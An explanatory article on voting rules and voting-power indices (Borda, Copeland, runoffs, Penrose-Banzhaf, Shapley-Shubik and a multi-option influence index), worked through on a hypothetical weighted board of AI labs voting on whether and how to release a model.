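# Voting rules and power on a weighted board of AI developers

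## How does a weighted board choose among several options?

A weighted board is a group that makes decisions by voting and whose members hold different numbers of votes. Shareholder meetings work this way, with one vote per share, and the International Monetary Fund weights its members' votes by their financial contributions. Here the members are AI developers ("labs"), and they vote on safety decisions, such as whether to release a new model and to whom. A lab's *weight* is the number of votes it casts, and it casts them all the same way.

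Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is an obvious basis for voting weights because it already brings a kind of control. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI collectively, the organisations that command compute also set the agenda for what gets built and evaluated. Investment is another possible basis. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a multinational effort to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work, in which each country's share of the vote follows its equity in the project. Some blockchain groups similarly weight votes by the tokens each member holds. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes this as their main method of governance and repeats the common criticism that it turns concentrated wealth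 into concentrated power. A board of labs could also use revenue, which company accounts already record.

Such a board is hypothetical, though OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a joint standards body, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), which The Straits Times published.

Labs negotiating over a board would probably argue hardest about the weights, but they would also have to choose a voting rule, the procedure that turns ballots into a decision. The same ballots and weights can produce quite different decisions under different rules.

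### Why yes or no is often not enough

Power on a board is easiest to study when every vote is yes or no, but many safety decisions involve more than two options. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe what the two companies were debating about their strongest models. One option was to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Another was to keep the models inside the company but let outsiders benefit through products for enterprise work, science or mathematics. Some people wanted to stop training new models altogether. With ordinary public release, there are at least four options, and none is simply the negation of another.

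Anthropic already uses limited release commercially. Its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, which lets Anthropic offer it more broadly. Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. A board could easily split "limited release" into several options, depending on who does the vetting and which capabilities the safeguards cover.

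With two options, the choice of rule makes no difference because there is only one comparison to make. *Weighted Committee Games* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2017) notes that the rules it studies, which include plurality, Borda and Copeland (all defined below), then reduce to the same weighted majority vote. With three or more options, there may be none that more than half the votes support, and majority support can mean different things. The winner could be the option with the most first places, the one that would beat each rival head-to-head, or the one that stands highest on the ballots overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* treats each of these as a serious answer, and each has a corresponding voting rule.

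### The ballots and the four rules

A *ranking* is a list of all the options from best to worst, without ties. A *profile* is the list of the members' rankings, one for each lab. A voting rule takes a profile and returns one winning option.

Weights enter in a simple way: a lab with 6 votes counts as 6 voters who all hand in the same ranking. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2020), in *Influence in Weighted Committees*, write this as

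r|w(P₁, …, Pₙ) = r(P₁ repeated w₁ times, …, Pₙ repeated wₙ times)

where r is an ordinary rule for equal voters, P₁ is the first member's ranking and w₁ is its weight. The notation keeps the rule and the weights apart, so that it is possible to hold one fixed and vary the other. It also carries an assumption. Real labs are not of one mind; Mills found that some insiders think the problem of controlling the models is fixable and others aren't convinced. The board sees none of that, only a single ranking with the lab's whole weight behind it.

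*Plurality* counts only first choices. Each option's total is the sum of the votes held by the labs that rank it first. The option with the largest total wins, even if it has well under half the votes.

*Plurality runoff*, which France uses to elect its president, begins with the same count. If one option has more than half the votes, it wins. Otherwise the board votes again between the two options with the largest totals, and each lab backs whichever it ranks higher.

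*Borda*, named after the eighteenth-century French theorist Jean-Charles de Borda, scores options by their position on each ballot. With m options, a ballot gives m−1 points to its first option, m−2 to its second, and so on down to 0 for its last, so three options get 2, 1 and 0. For each option, the board multiplies the points from each lab by that lab's weight and adds the results. The option with the highest total wins.

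*Copeland* compares the options two at a time. In each contest, the labs' votes go to whichever option they prefer, and the option with more votes wins. The option that wins the most contests wins overall. There are three contests with three options and ten with five. An option that beats every other is a *Condorcet winner*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and opponent. If there is one, it wins under Copeland, because every other option has lost at least one contest.

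The examples below assume that labs report their true rankings. A board would also need a way to break ties.

### The release decision

Suppose three labs, A, B and C, hold 6, 5 and 3 votes, 14 in all. One of them has trained a new model, and the board must decide what happens to it. *Release* means anyone can buy access, *limited release* means only vetted organisations can, and *hold back* means the model stays inside the lab (which, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, does not by itself make a model safe). The labs rank the options as follows.

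| Lab | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | release | limited release | hold back |
| B | 5 | hold back | limited release | release |
| C | 3 | limited release | hold back | release |

No option has a majority of first choices. If the board held a separate yes-or-no vote on each option, and each lab voted yes only on its favourite, release would fail by 6 to 8, holding back by 5 to 9 and limited release by 3 to 11. The board would have rejected every option it had, so it needs a rule for choosing among the three.

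Under plurality, release wins with 6 votes, against 5 for holding back and 3 for limited release.

Under plurality runoff, the two options with the most votes, release and hold back, go to a second vote, and limited release drops out. A still casts its 6 votes for release. C now votes with B because C would rather hold the model back than release it to everyone, so hold back wins by 8 to 6.

Copeland needs three contests:

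| Contest | For the winner | For the loser |
|---|---|---|
| limited release beats release | 8 (B and C) | 6 (A) |
| limited release beats hold back | 9 (A and C) | 5 (B) |
| hold back beats release | 8 (B and C) | 6 (A) |

Limited release wins both of its head-to-head contests, so it is the Condorcet winner and the Copeland winner. Two of the three labs rank it second, which adds nothing to its plurality score and causes its elimination in the runoff.

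Limited release also wins under the Borda count. It gets 6 × 1 from A, 5 × 1 from B and 3 × 2 from C, for a total of 17 points. Hold back gets nothing from A, 5 × 2 from B and 3 × 1 from C, for a total of 13. Release gets 6 × 2 from A and nothing from B or C, so it comes last with 12.

So the plurality winner is the option with the fewest Borda points, and it loses to either alternative in a head-to-head vote. Borda noticed this possibility in 1784, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the most pervasive problem with plurality. Here it results from vote splitting, because B and C together hold 8 votes and both rank release last, but they vote for different alternatives.

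With the same weights and preferences throughout, each lab gets its first choice under at least one rule. Lab A gets its first choice under plurality, B under the runoff, and C under both Copeland and Borda, even though C has only 3 of the 14 votes.

### The same board with other rankings

These results depend on how the labs rank the options. With different rankings, plurality might not suit the largest lab, and Copeland and Borda might not suit the smallest or favour compromise.

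Suppose B and C both rank limited release first, release second and hold back third, while A ranks release first, hold back second and limited release third. Limited release has 8 of the 14 first-choice votes, an outright majority, so it wins under plurality, plurality runoff and Copeland. Under Borda, release wins with 20 points (6 × 2 from A and 8 × 1 from B and C), while limited release has 8 × 2 = 16 and hold back has 6. Borda is the only rule under which A, the largest lab, gets its first choice. The Borda result depends on how A ranks its last two options. If A had placed limited release second, limited release would have won by 22 points to 20.

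Borda and Copeland can disagree like this even though both use the same two-way contests. An option's Borda score is the total number of votes it receives in all its contests. In the original profile, limited release received 8 votes against release and 9 against hold back, for the 17 points found above. Copeland counts only the number of contests an option wins, so winning 8 to 6 is worth as much as winning 14 to 0. In the profile where B and C agree, release loses narrowly to limited release but beats hold back 14 to 0, and under Borda the large win more than makes up for the narrow loss.

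Theorists have argued since the eighteenth century about whether a landslide should count for more than a narrow win, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dispute as unsettled. Supporters of the Condorcet winner argue that it is stable, because no challenger can defeat it in a majority vote. The best-known reply comes from the mathematician Donald Saari and uses one of Condorcet's own examples, with 81 equal voters and three options, X, Y and Z. X beats Y by 41 to 40 and beats Z easily, so X is the Condorcet winner, but Y has more Borda points, 109 to 101. Saari observes that some of the voters form symmetrical groups. Ten rank the options X, Y, Z; ten rank them Y, Z, X; and ten rank them Z, X, Y. Three more voters form a similar cycle in the opposite direction. Saari argues that these groups should cancel out, since they favour no option over any other. That leaves 28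 voters who put Y first and 20 who put X first, so Y looks like the better choice. Anyone who accepts the cancelling step has a reason to prefer Borda here, but those who think that a majority for X over Y settles the matter will reject that step.

Circles like these cause a more practical difficulty for Copeland. Suppose the labs rank the options this way:

| Lab | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
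|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | release | limited release | hold back |
| B | 5 | limited release | hold back | release |
| C | 3 | hold back | release | limited release |

Release beats limited release by 9 to 5. Limited release beats hold back by 11 to 3. Hold back beats release by 8 to 6. Every option has one win and one defeat, so there is no Condorcet winner, and Copeland ends in a three-way tie. This is Condorcet's paradox, in which each lab's ranking is consistent but the majority preferences form a cycle. The other rules still produce a winner. Release wins under plurality with 6 votes and in the runoff by 9 to 5. Limited release wins under Borda with 16 points, against 15 for release and 11 for hold back.

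On the original profile, B preferred a runoff and did worst under plurality. On this one, B prefers Borda, which gives it its first choice, while a runoff and plurality both give it its last.

### Five rules and five winners

The rules can differ more when there are more options. Kurz and colleagues constructed an example with four members, who hold 5, 4, 3 and 2 votes, and five options, a to e. It includes a fifth rule, *instant runoff*, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first-choice votes and passes each ballot that had it first to the next remaining option on that ballot, until one option has more than half the votes. With three options this is the same as plurality runoff, because dropping the weakest leaves the top two, but with five options the two rules can give different results.

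| Member | Votes | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | c, b, a, e, d |
| 2 | 4 | d, a, b, e, c |
| 3 | 3 | e, b, a, d, c |
| 4 | 2 | a, e, d, b, c |

Five rules give five different winners, so that every option on the ballot wins under one of them.

| Rule | Winner | How it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | c | 5 first-choice votes, against 4 for d, 3 for e, 2 for a and none for b |
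| Plurality runoff | d | beats c by 9 to 5 in the second vote |
| Instant runoff | e | beats c by 9 to 5 after b, a and d drop out |
| Copeland | b | beats all four rivals |
| Borda | a | 36 points, against 34 for b |

Option b is the Condorcet winner. It beats a and d by 8 to 6, and c and e by 9 to 5. But no member ranks it first, so it gets no votes under plurality and is eliminated first in the instant runoff. Option c wins under plurality even though every member except the one that ranks it first ranks it last.

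The two runoff rules choose different winners because of 2 votes. Under plurality runoff, c and d go straight to the second vote, and d wins. Under instant runoff, b drops out first, then a, and member 4's 2 votes pass to e. That raises e from 3 votes to 5 and leaves d with the fewest, at 4, so d drops out and member 2's votes pass to e.

Margins again explain the difference between a and b. Option a loses to b with 6 votes, but it gets 9 votes against c, 10 against d and 11 against e, for a total of 36 points. Option b wins all four of its contests, but by smaller margins, and gets 34 points.

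This constructed case doesn't show how often the rules would disagree on a real board. If members had similar views, most rules would pick the same winner most of the time. But the case does show that even when members agree on the weights and vote honestly, the winner can depend on which sensible rule the board uses.

### Choosing the rule before the rankings

Once the rankings are known, each member can work out which rule to ask for. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019), in an earlier version of *Influence in Weighted Committees*, show this with a hiring committee whose three groups have 6, 5 and 3 members, the same weights as labs A, B and C. There are five applicants, and each group has its own favourite. Each favourite wins under a different rule, so the largest group should press for plurality, the middle group for a plurality runoff and the smallest for pairwise comparisons. The labs are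 in the same position in the original release decision. If they were still arguing about the voting rule after the model was trained and the rankings were known, they would in effect be arguing about release.

Boards often adopt a voting rule in advance, though, and keep it for many decisions. The labs would write theirs into a charter before knowing which models would come up or how each lab would rank them. Three options allow six rankings, so three labs can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. Five options allow 120 rankings, which makes 120 × 120 × 120 = 1,728,000 profiles. A lab that signs the charter accepts one rule for all of them. Lab A will do well under plurality on some profiles but would have done better under Borda on others. Lab C may get its first choice with 3 votes in one decision and have no effect on the next.

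If the board adopts a rule before anyone knows the rankings, a lab would want to know before signing how much influence the rule gives it across the whole range of profiles, and whether a few more votes or a different rule would increase that influence more.

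## Why is a lab's share of the votes not its power on a yes-or-no vote?

Researchers have had a way to measure this kind of influence in votes with only two options since the 1940s. They needed one because vote shares can be badly misleading, as the three-lab board shows. Suppose the board votes yes or no on releasing a model, and approval takes 8 of the 14 votes. Together, A and B have 11 votes, A and C have 9, and B and C have 8, so any two labs can approve the release and no lab can do it alone. Although A has twice as many votes as C, each needs the support of exactly one other lab.

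Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, gives a similar example with members who hold 48, 37 and 15 percent of the votes. The same groups would win if the weights were 49, 48 and 2, or if each member had one vote.

### Counting the cases in which a vote matters

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, proposed the measure in 1946. He first defined a voter's power as the amount by which their chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, according to Felsenthal and Machover's *Voting Power Measurement* (2004). If everyone votes at random, a person whose vote has no effect still agrees with the result half the time. In 1952 he doubled the figure, which made it equal to the probability that the voter decides the result.

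Few people noticed, and in 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf came up with much the same idea independently. He was criticising the use of weighted voting to give citizens an equal say in American legislatures, and he counted the combinations of votes in which each legislator could change the outcome. A New York court relied on his article two years later, in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*.

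A member is *pivotal* if switching its vote would switch the decision. The *Penrose-Banzhaf index* is the probability that a member is pivotal when every pattern of votes is equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin. To calculate it for one member, list every group of other members that might vote yes, including the empty group. With n members there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such groups. Then count the groups that fail without the member and pass with it, and divide by the number of groups. In symbols, member i's score is

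PBᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and v(S) is 1 if the group has enough votes to pass a proposal and 0 if it doesn't. The bracket equals 1 when i is pivotal and 0 otherwise.

For lab C there are four groups to check:

| Other labs voting yes | Votes without C | Votes with C | Is C pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 3 | no |
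| A | 6 | 9 | yes |
| B | 5 | 8 | yes |
| A and B | 11 | 14 | no |

C is pivotal in two cases out of four and scores 1/2. The same count for A and B also gives 1/2 each.

Treating each lab's vote as a coin toss reflects ignorance about which proposals will come up, not a belief that labs vote at random. Labs signing a charter are in roughly that position. Penrose defended the assumption by saying that future votes are hard to predict and so look more random from outside than they do to the voter. Kurz and colleagues, more cautiously, treat such scores as a description of the voting rules and warn against using them to measure who actually gets their way in an institution, where alliances and related preferences also matter.

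### What happens when the quota rises

The *quota* is the total weight a proposal needs to pass. A board worried about hasty releases might require a two-thirds supermajority. Two thirds of 14 is a little over 9, so the quota would be 10. A and B can still reach it together, but A and C now fall one vote short, and B and C fall two short. C's votes never matter, because a proposal passes without C if A and B both vote yes and fails even with C if either votes no. Theorists call such a member a *null player*, and C's score is 0 even though it holds 21 percent of the votes.

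The results for every quota from a simple majority to unanimity are as follows.

| Quota | What a proposal needs | A | B | C | Chance that a proposal passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | any two labs | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 9 | A, and either B or C | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 10 or 11 | both A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 12, 13 or 14 | all three labs | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

As the quota rises, C's score goes from 1/2 to 1/4 to 0 and back to 1/4. A two-thirds rule would make releases less likely here, as its drafters intended, but it would also leave the decision entirely to A and B, even if C were the most cautious of the three. A small lab can therefore lose power under a supermajority rule, although it might expect the rule to protect it by requiring wider agreement.

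Raising the quota from 8 to 9 also matters a lot, because B and C can then no longer pass anything together. A gains a *veto*, meaning that no proposal passes without it. The best-known vetoes belong to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Napel shows that ordinary weights can reproduce these vetoes, leaving abstentions aside. Suppose each permanent member has 7 votes, each of the ten other members has 1, and the quota is 39. If one permanent member votes no, the rest have at most 38 votes.

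A *dictator* has more power than a member with only a veto, because it can pass a proposal alone as well as block one, so the board's decision always matches its vote. If A held 8 of the 14 votes, B held 4 and C held 2, then A would be a dictator at a quota of 8, and B and C would both be null players. Raising the quota to 10 would help both small labs, because A would then need either B or C, and the scores would be 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. At 11, C would be a null player again. A supermajority can therefore either remove a small member's power or restore it, so its effect has to be calculated for the actual weights.

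Under unanimity, every lab has a veto, yet each scores only 1/4 in the table. A distinction the sociologist James Coleman drew in 1971 between two kinds of power helps explain this. Felsenthal and Machover restate Coleman's power to prevent action as the probability that a member is pivotal given that a proposal has passed. The power to initiate action is the same probability given that it has failed. At a quota of 8, each lab scores 1/2 on both. Under unanimity, each lab could have stopped every proposal that passed, so its power to prevent action is 1. But proposals fail in seven of the eight voting patterns, and a given lab could have changed the result in only one of those seven by switching its vote, so its power to initiate action is 1/7.

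Machover (2007) observes in *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* that governments care much more about blocking than about initiating, which pushes quotas up. He found that with 27 member states, the Council's ability to pass anything became dangerously small at a quota of about 73 percent.

Labs might have the same preference for vetoes, but the effect of a veto depends on how the charter words the question. A high quota favours holding a model back if the lab needs the board's approval to release it, but favours release if the lab may go ahead unless the board votes to stop it.

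### Luxembourg's one vote

The standard example of a null player is Luxembourg in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958 to 1972, Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Since the other five countries each had an even number of votes, their total in favour of a proposal was always even. If it was 12 or more, the proposal passed without Luxembourg, and if it was 10 or less, Luxembourg's one vote could not bring the total to 12.

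Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, gives the Penrose-Banzhaf scores as 0.3125 for each large country, 0.1875 for Belgium and the Netherlands, and 0 for Luxembourg. But Mayer thinks the textbook version leaves out too much. The simple 12-vote rule applied only when the Council was acting on a proposal from the European Commission. Otherwise at least four of the six countries also had to agree, which gave Luxembourg a little power. If Germany, France and Italy voted yes and Belgium and the Netherlands voted no, the measure had the 12 votes it needed but the support of only three countries, and Luxembourg could be the fourth. This is one of the 32 ways the other five countries could vote, so Luxembourg's score was about 0.03. Every country also had a veto until the end of 1965.

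Luxembourg also had close ties with Belgium and the Netherlands. Suppose the three had first voted among themselves, with any two able to decide, and then cast all 5 of their votes together. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* calculates that each would then have scored 0.1875. Luxembourg's score would have risen from zero, while the scores of Belgium and the Netherlands would have stayed the same. If C were a null player on the lab board, it too might gain more from a side agreement than from an extra vote.

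A new member can also give a null player some power. Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power*, a blog post, notes that if another country with 1 vote had joined under the same quota, it and Luxembourg could together have changed a result. Something similar happens on the lab board if lab D joins with 1 vote. The total is now 15 votes, and two thirds of that is 10. A, C and D can reach 10 without B, so C is no longer a null player. A scores 5/8 and B scores 3/8. C and D each score 1/8, even though C has three times as many votes as D.

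### Shares of power and the order of joining

The scores on a board need not add up to 1, because several members can be pivotal at once, or none. At a quota of 8, the three labs' scores add up to 3/2. Many analysts therefore divide each score by the total. This *normalised* index gives each member's share of the power, but it is no longer the probability of any event, and it can mislead when someone compares two rules. When the quota rises from 8 to 10, A's normalised score rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although its raw score stays at 1/2. The normalised score rises because C's raw score falls to 0, which reduces the total. Felsenthal and Machover call it an error to infer a gain in power from a higher normalised score, and admit that they had done so themselves.

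The main alternative is the *Shapley-Shubik index*, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954. It treats members as joining the yes side one at a time, with every order equally likely. A member's score is the fraction of orders in which it is pivotal, meaning that its votes first bring the total up to the quota. The scores always add up to 1. Three labs can join in six orders. At a quota of 8, the second lab to join is always pivotal, and each lab comes second in two of the six orders, so each scores 1/3.

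The formula adds up the same pivotal cases as before but weights them differently:

SSᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where s is the number of members in S and, for example, 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. With three labs, the weight is 1/3 if neither or both of the others vote yes, and 1/6 for each case in which just one does. C is pivotal in the two cases with one other yes vote, which gives 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. The Penrose-Banzhaf index gives every case a weight of 1/4, and so C gets 1/2.

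The Penrose-Banzhaf index assumes that every *pattern* of votes by the other members is equally likely, and even splits are common because more patterns produce them. The Shapley-Shubik index instead assumes that every *number* of yes votes is equally likely, which makes lopsided votes more common. That might suit a board whose members tend to like or dislike the same proposals.

The indices also came from different ideas of power. Shapley and Shubik worked in cooperative game theory, which studies how groups divide what they win, and Felsenthal and Machover read the Shapley-Shubik index as a member's expected share of a fixed prize. Coleman objected that a committee usually decides whether to do something, and that the winners can't divide the consequences among themselves. This seems right for safety decisions, because if the board releases a dangerous model, the labs that voted against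 it bear the risk too. The Shapley-Shubik scores also stay at 1/3 each whether the board uses a simple majority or unanimity, even though a single lab can block a proposal only under unanimity.

The Shapley-Shubik index is still relevant when members bargain before they vote. Napel explains that the most enthusiastic members presumably join a proposal first, so the pivotal member is the least enthusiastic one whose support it needs, and can demand concessions on the details. Labs would probably negotiate the terms of a release in this way. For the narrower question of who can change the decision, though, Penrose-Banzhaf is the more direct measure. Either way, the two indices never rank two members in opposite orders on a weighted yes-or-no vote.

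Members' power is often closer to proportional to their votes on larger boards. In 1787 Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American Constitutional Convention, complained that the large states would have disproportionate power in the House of Representatives if each state's members voted together. But Felsenthal and Machover calculated that the 13 states' power would have been almost exactly proportional to their votes. *L S Penrose's limit theorem* (2005), a simulation study, found that the ratio between two members' Penrose-Banzhaf scores generally approaches the ratio between their votes as boards grow, but only for a quota of 50 percent. The ratio between their Shapley-Shubik scores did so at every quota below 100 percent.

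Large boards can also change their quotas with less effect on their members' power. *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (2026) found that new quotas could raise the share of coalitions that win from 13.2 to 20.8 percent without changing any country's Shapley-Shubik score by as much as 3.5 percent. On a board of three or four labs, raising the quota by one vote can greatly change how power is divided.

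### Why the square-root law is about countries

Penrose's larger purpose in 1946 was to find fair voting weights for the United Nations. Suppose each country's citizens vote on a question and a delegate then casts the country's vote in a world assembly. A citizen's influence depends on the citizen's chance of deciding the national result and the delegate's chance of deciding the result in the assembly.

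In a country with n voters, one person decides the national result only if all the others split evenly. If they vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, the probability of this is about √(2/(πn)), or roughly 1 in 1,250 in a country with a million voters and 1 in 12,500 in a country with a hundred million. The larger country has a hundred times as many voters, but each voter's chance of deciding the result is a tenth as large. For all citizens to have equal influence, the larger country's delegate should therefore have ten times as much power in the assembly. In general, a delegate's power should be proportional to the square root of the country's population, a rule known as *Penrose's square-root law*. The law applies to delegates' power, which may not be proportional to their votes.

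Kirsch (2006) stresses in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* that the law depends heavily on citizens voting independently of one another. The law has had little political success. Poland argued for a version of it at the European Union's June 2007 summit and, according to Machover, won almost no support.

The law is meant to equalise the influence of people who vote through delegates, so it gives no reason to weight labs by the square root of their compute. A lab with twice as many chips or twice as much money does not represent twice as many voters. The law could apply to a board of countries, such as the multinational project that Forethought proposes, if the founders wanted to treat all citizens equally. Forethought's plan, however, ties votes to investment.

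### Why these indices cannot compare voting rules

None of these calculations depends on whether the charter uses plurality, plurality runoff, Borda or Copeland. With only two options, all four rules are the same majority vote, so each of the three labs scores 1/2 under any of them.

With three options, as in the release decision, the voting rule alone can determine which lab gets its first choice. Kurz and colleagues warn that a power index designed for two options can be quite misleading for an institution that decides among more. A measure that distinguishes between voting rules has to account for how the outcome changes when a lab changes its ranking of all the options. With only two options, that change is a switch between yes and no.

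## How can power be measured when there are three or more options?

A lab that ranks three options has six possible rankings, so it could change its ranking in five ways, some of which might alter the board's decision. Kurz and colleagues built an index that accounts for this. They draw a ranking for every member at random, replace one member's ranking with a different random one, and check whether the winner changes. The more often it does, the more influence that member has.

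The index does not depend on why a ranking changed. A lab might have seen a new safety evaluation the night before the vote, traded its support for a favour on another decision, made a mistake on the ballot, or sold its vote.

### The formula and its scale

Member i's raw score is

Rᵢ = Σ Σ Δ(P, Pᵢ′) / [(m!)ⁿ × (m! − 1)]

n is the number of members and m is the number of options, so m! is the number of possible rankings (6 for three options). P is a profile, Pᵢ is member i's ranking in that profile, and Pᵢ′ is the ranking that replaces it while everyone else's stays the same. Δ is 1 if the winner changes and 0 if it doesn't. The first sum runs over all the profiles, and the second over all the rankings that i could switch to. With three labs and three options, there are 216 × 5 = 1,080 cases for each lab. The raw score is the fraction of these cases in which the winner changes.

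This formula treats every profile as equally likely, an assumption called *impartial culture*. The assumption reflects ignorance about future decisions, as the coin tosses do in the Penrose-Banzhaf index. Kurz and colleagues also give a version for members whose rankings tend to agree.

Even a dictator's raw score falls short of 1. The six rankings form three pairs with the same first choice, and if a dictator merely swaps its second and third options, the decision stays the same. Only 4 of its 5 possible changes matter, so its raw score is 4/5. Kurz and colleagues therefore divide every raw score by the dictator's, which gives

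Iᵢ = Σ Σ Δ(P, Pᵢ′) / [(m!)ⁿ × (m! − (m − 1)!)]

where (m − 1)! is the number of rankings that share a given first choice. The divisor is 4/5 for three options, 18/23 for four and 96/119 for five. From here on, *influence* means this scaled score, which is 0 for a null player and 1 for a dictator.

If a lab's influence is 0.5, the decision is on average half as sensitive to its ranking as it would be if the lab were a dictator. With three options, the chance that a change in the lab's ranking changes the decision is 4/5 of 0.5, or 40 percent, rather than 50 percent. *The Art and Beauty of Voting Power* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2021) expresses the same idea using *swings*, which are changes of ranking that alter the winner. With three members and three options, a dictator has 216 × 4 = 864 swings, so a member with 432 has an influence of 0.5.

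A member with all the votes is a dictator under plurality, plurality runoff, Borda and Copeland, but not under *antiplurality*, which *The Art and Beauty of Voting Power* also covers. Under antiplurality, members vote against their last choice, and the option with the fewest votes against it wins. A member with all the votes can stop its last choice from winning, but the other two options then tie. If a fixed order of the options breaks the tie, that member's influence is only 2/3.

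With two options, the new index equals the Penrose-Banzhaf index. A lab can only switch between yes and no, and a dictator's switch always changes the outcome, so the divisor is 1. Each pattern of the other labs' votes appears in two profiles, one where the lab votes yes and one where it votes no, and the lab is pivotal in both or in neither. At a quota of 8, lab C is therefore pivotal in 4 of 8 profiles instead of 2 of 4 patterns, which is still 1/2.

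### Counting swings under Borda

Kurz and colleagues show how the counting works with their 6, 5 and 3 committee, using Borda and one particular profile. On the lab board, their profile looks like this:

| Lab | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | limited release | hold back | release |
| B | 5 | release | limited release | hold back |
| C | 3 | hold back | limited release | release |

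Limited release wins with 20 points (6 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 3 × 1). Hold back has 12 and release has 10. The next table gives the winner and its points for each ranking a lab could submit while the other two labs keep theirs.

| Ranking submitted | If A submits it | If B submits it | If C submits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| release, limited release, hold back | release, 22 | limited release, 20 (actual) | limited release, 20 |
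| release, hold back, limited release | release, 22 | hold back, 17 | limited release, 17 |
| limited release, release, hold back | limited release, 20 | limited release, 25 | limited release, 23 |
| limited release, hold back, release | limited release, 20 (actual) | limited release, 25 | limited release, 23 |
| hold back, release, limited release | hold back, 18 | hold back, 22 | limited release, 17 |
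| hold back, limited release, release | hold back, 18 | hold back, 22 | limited release, 20 (actual) |

Four of the five ways A could change its ranking would alter the winner. Given these rankings from B and C, whichever option A ranks first wins, so A is as powerful as a dictator.

Three of B's five changes alter the winner, each time from limited release, B's second choice, to holding back, its last. The index still counts them because it measures whether a lab can change the decision, not whether the lab prefers the result. None of C's changes alters the winner. This profile therefore adds 4 swings to A's total, 3 to B's and none to C's.

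A shortcut makes it manageable to count the swings in the other 215 profiles by hand. In each column of the table, two labs' rankings stay fixed and the third lab's vary. If the six rankings split evenly between two winners, as in B's column, each ranking has three alternatives that produce the other winner, which makes 6 × 3 = 18 swings. If they split evenly among three winners, as in A's column, each has four alternatives that change the winner, which makes 6 × 4 = 24. A five-to-one split gives 10, and a column with only one winner gives none.

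The other two labs can have 36 different pairs of rankings. But renaming the options turns each pair into five others with the same number of swings, so only six pairs need checking. For C's influence, fix A's ranking as release, limited release, hold back, and vary B's:

| B's ranking | Winners across C's six rankings | C's swings |
|---|---|---|
| release, limited release, hold back | release 6 | 0 |
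| release, hold back, limited release | release 6 | 0 |
| limited release, release, hold back | release 3, limited release 3 | 18 |
| limited release, hold back, release | limited release 5, release 1 | 10 |
| hold back, release, limited release | release 6 | 0 |
| hold back, limited release, release | 2 each | 24 |

These add up to 52, and 6 × 52 = 312, so C's influence is 312/864, or about 0.36. C has full control when A and B rank the options in exactly opposite orders, but it has no control in half of all cases.

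The same method gives A 98 swings and B 86, and each count is then multiplied by 6. Influence is therefore 588/864, or 0.68, for A and 516/864, or 0.60, for B. Kurz and colleagues found the same values by computer. Each of the three labs scored 1/2 in a simple-majority vote with two options, but adding a third option under Borda makes their scores differ.

The three scores add up to about 1.64. As with yes-or-no votes, the total needn't be 1, because sometimes two or more labs can each change the same decision, as A and B can in the worked profile.

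### How much a tie-break can matter

The shortcut relies on Borda treating all the options alike, which it does here because these weights never produce a tie. When ties do occur, Kurz and colleagues break them by a fixed order of the options, which can affect the scores of small members.

*The Art and Beauty of Voting Power* describes a sports club whose four groups hold 5, 4, 3 and 1 votes and choose among three candidates by plurality. The smallest group's influence is about 0.07, and all of it comes from ties. Its single vote matters only when the other three groups support different candidates. It can then raise the second group's candidate from 4 votes to 5, creating a tie with the largest group's candidate. The second group's candidate wins if the fixed tie-breaking order ranks that candidate higher. If the club's rules settled every tie in favour of the largest group, the smallest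 would be a null player, meaning it would have no influence. A lab board's charter would need to specify how ties are broken before anyone could calculate a small lab's influence with confidence.

### Other ways to count a member's influence

Kurz and colleagues discuss two alternatives to testing a random change of ranking, both of which also agree with the Penrose-Banzhaf index when there are two options. The first records, for each profile, whether *any* change of the member's ranking would alter the decision. The second counts how many other winners the member could bring about.

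Another variation limits the size of the random change. A lab that ranks release first, limited release second and hold back third could swap the first two or the last two, but couldn't reverse its whole ranking at once. This seems closer to how a lab might change its mind after one new piece of evidence. Mayer (2018), in *Essays on Voting Power*, found that the restriction changed the scores moderately but left the general pattern much the same.

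The hand count above is enough to calculate all four measures for the lab board under Borda, each scaled so that a dictator scores 1.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random change to any other ranking | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Random swap of neighbouring options | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Whether any change could matter | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Number of other winners the lab could bring about | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

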